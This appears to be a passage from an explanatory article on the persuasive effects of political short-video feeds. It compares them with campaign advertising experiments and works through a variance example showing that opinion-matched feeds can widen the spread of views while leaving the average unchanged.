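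Large studies can also give an exaggerated picture if readers single out the significant results. The standard errors in the survey by Gelman and Margalit were about 0.05, so a summary of only the significant estimates would include just the largest ones, those of about 0.1 or more. The same caution applies to the two exceptions among the twelve recommender comparisons by Liu and colleagues.

### How do the shifts compare with political advertising?

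Political scientists have pooled many experiments on campaign persuasion and found small average effects. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in US general elections was zero.

In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck analyzed 59 experiments that tested ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by less than one percentage point.

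In a larger 2024 analysis, Luke Hewitt and colleagues examined 617 ads that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The ads differed in persuasiveness by small but politically meaningful amounts, and common theories were poor at predicting which would work best. The small number of videos in many feed experiments is therefore a serious limitation, because a different selection might have produced a noticeably different result.

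By this measure, the influencer clips about China were several times as persuasive as an average presidential ad. The gap may reflect the subject matter rather than any unique power of short video. The ads ran mid-campaign and concerned candidates whom voters already knew well, while most Americans hear much less about life in Shenzhen.

Chmel and colleagues write that the effects they found exceed those of typical campaign outreach and partisan media. For policy views, this claim depends on comparing followers of progressive creators with followers of non-political ones, as the table does. The policy views of those who followed progressive creators did not differ clearly from those of people who had received no recommendations, and the comparison with this second group doesn't show that creators outperform ordinary campaigning.

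### From one viewer to a whole population

A shift of 1% on a five-point scale is equivalent to four in every hundred viewers moving up one step, or 400,000 people in an audience of ten million. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people discuss fake news, cites estimates that partisan television channels such as Fox News changed votes by 0.15 to 0.7 percentage points. It notes that effects of this size may have decided the US presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million, and even the lowest estimate, 0.15%, would amount to about 9,000 votes there.

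Trials may be unable to detect effects this small. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough suitable people for such long sessions, and they warn that effects smaller than their study could detect may always be difficult to identify under controlled conditions. Their null results therefore do not rule out a shift large enough to matter in a close vote.

A small average effect in an experiment does not necessarily mean a large effect on a country. The advertising experiments show that a slightly warmer rating changes few votes. Opponents also respond with their own videos, which can offset the effect, as the mixed clips about China's draft law did. Incerti and colleagues add that pro-China clips might lose some of their effect if many more people saw them.

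Opposite feeds can also cancel out in the average while pulling people apart. Suppose ratings of a politician follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A favorable feed raises a viewer's rating by d points, and a hostile one lowers it by d. If half of viewers get each feed, then:

new variance = old variance + d² + 2d × covariance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance measures how closely the feeds match earlier opinions, with a favorable feed counted as +1 and a hostile one as -1. It is zero if the feeds are random and about 0.8 if all the favorable feeds go to the half of viewers with the higher ratings. The table uses d = 0.28, half the gap that Du and colleagues found.

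| Who gets which feed | Change in the average rating | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the hostile feed | -0.28 | 1.00 |
| Half get each feed at random | 0 | 1.04 |
| Each half gets the feed it agrees with | 0 | 1.23 |
| Each half gets the feed it disagrees with | 0 | 0.80 |

In the first case, the average opinion moves but the spread of opinions stays the same. In the third, opinions move apart while the average stays the same, so a poll that reported only the average would not show the change. The effect on each individual is the same size in every case, but the spread widens by 23% when feeds match people's opinions, compared with 4% when feeds are random.

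The TikTok audits suggest that political feeds resemble the third case more than the others. But the 23% is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that praise moves a fan as far as it moves a critic. Under the averaging theory, videos that match an existing opinion hardly change it. Such feeds might therefore preserve a division more than they widen it, by keeping each side from seeing videos that could change its mind.
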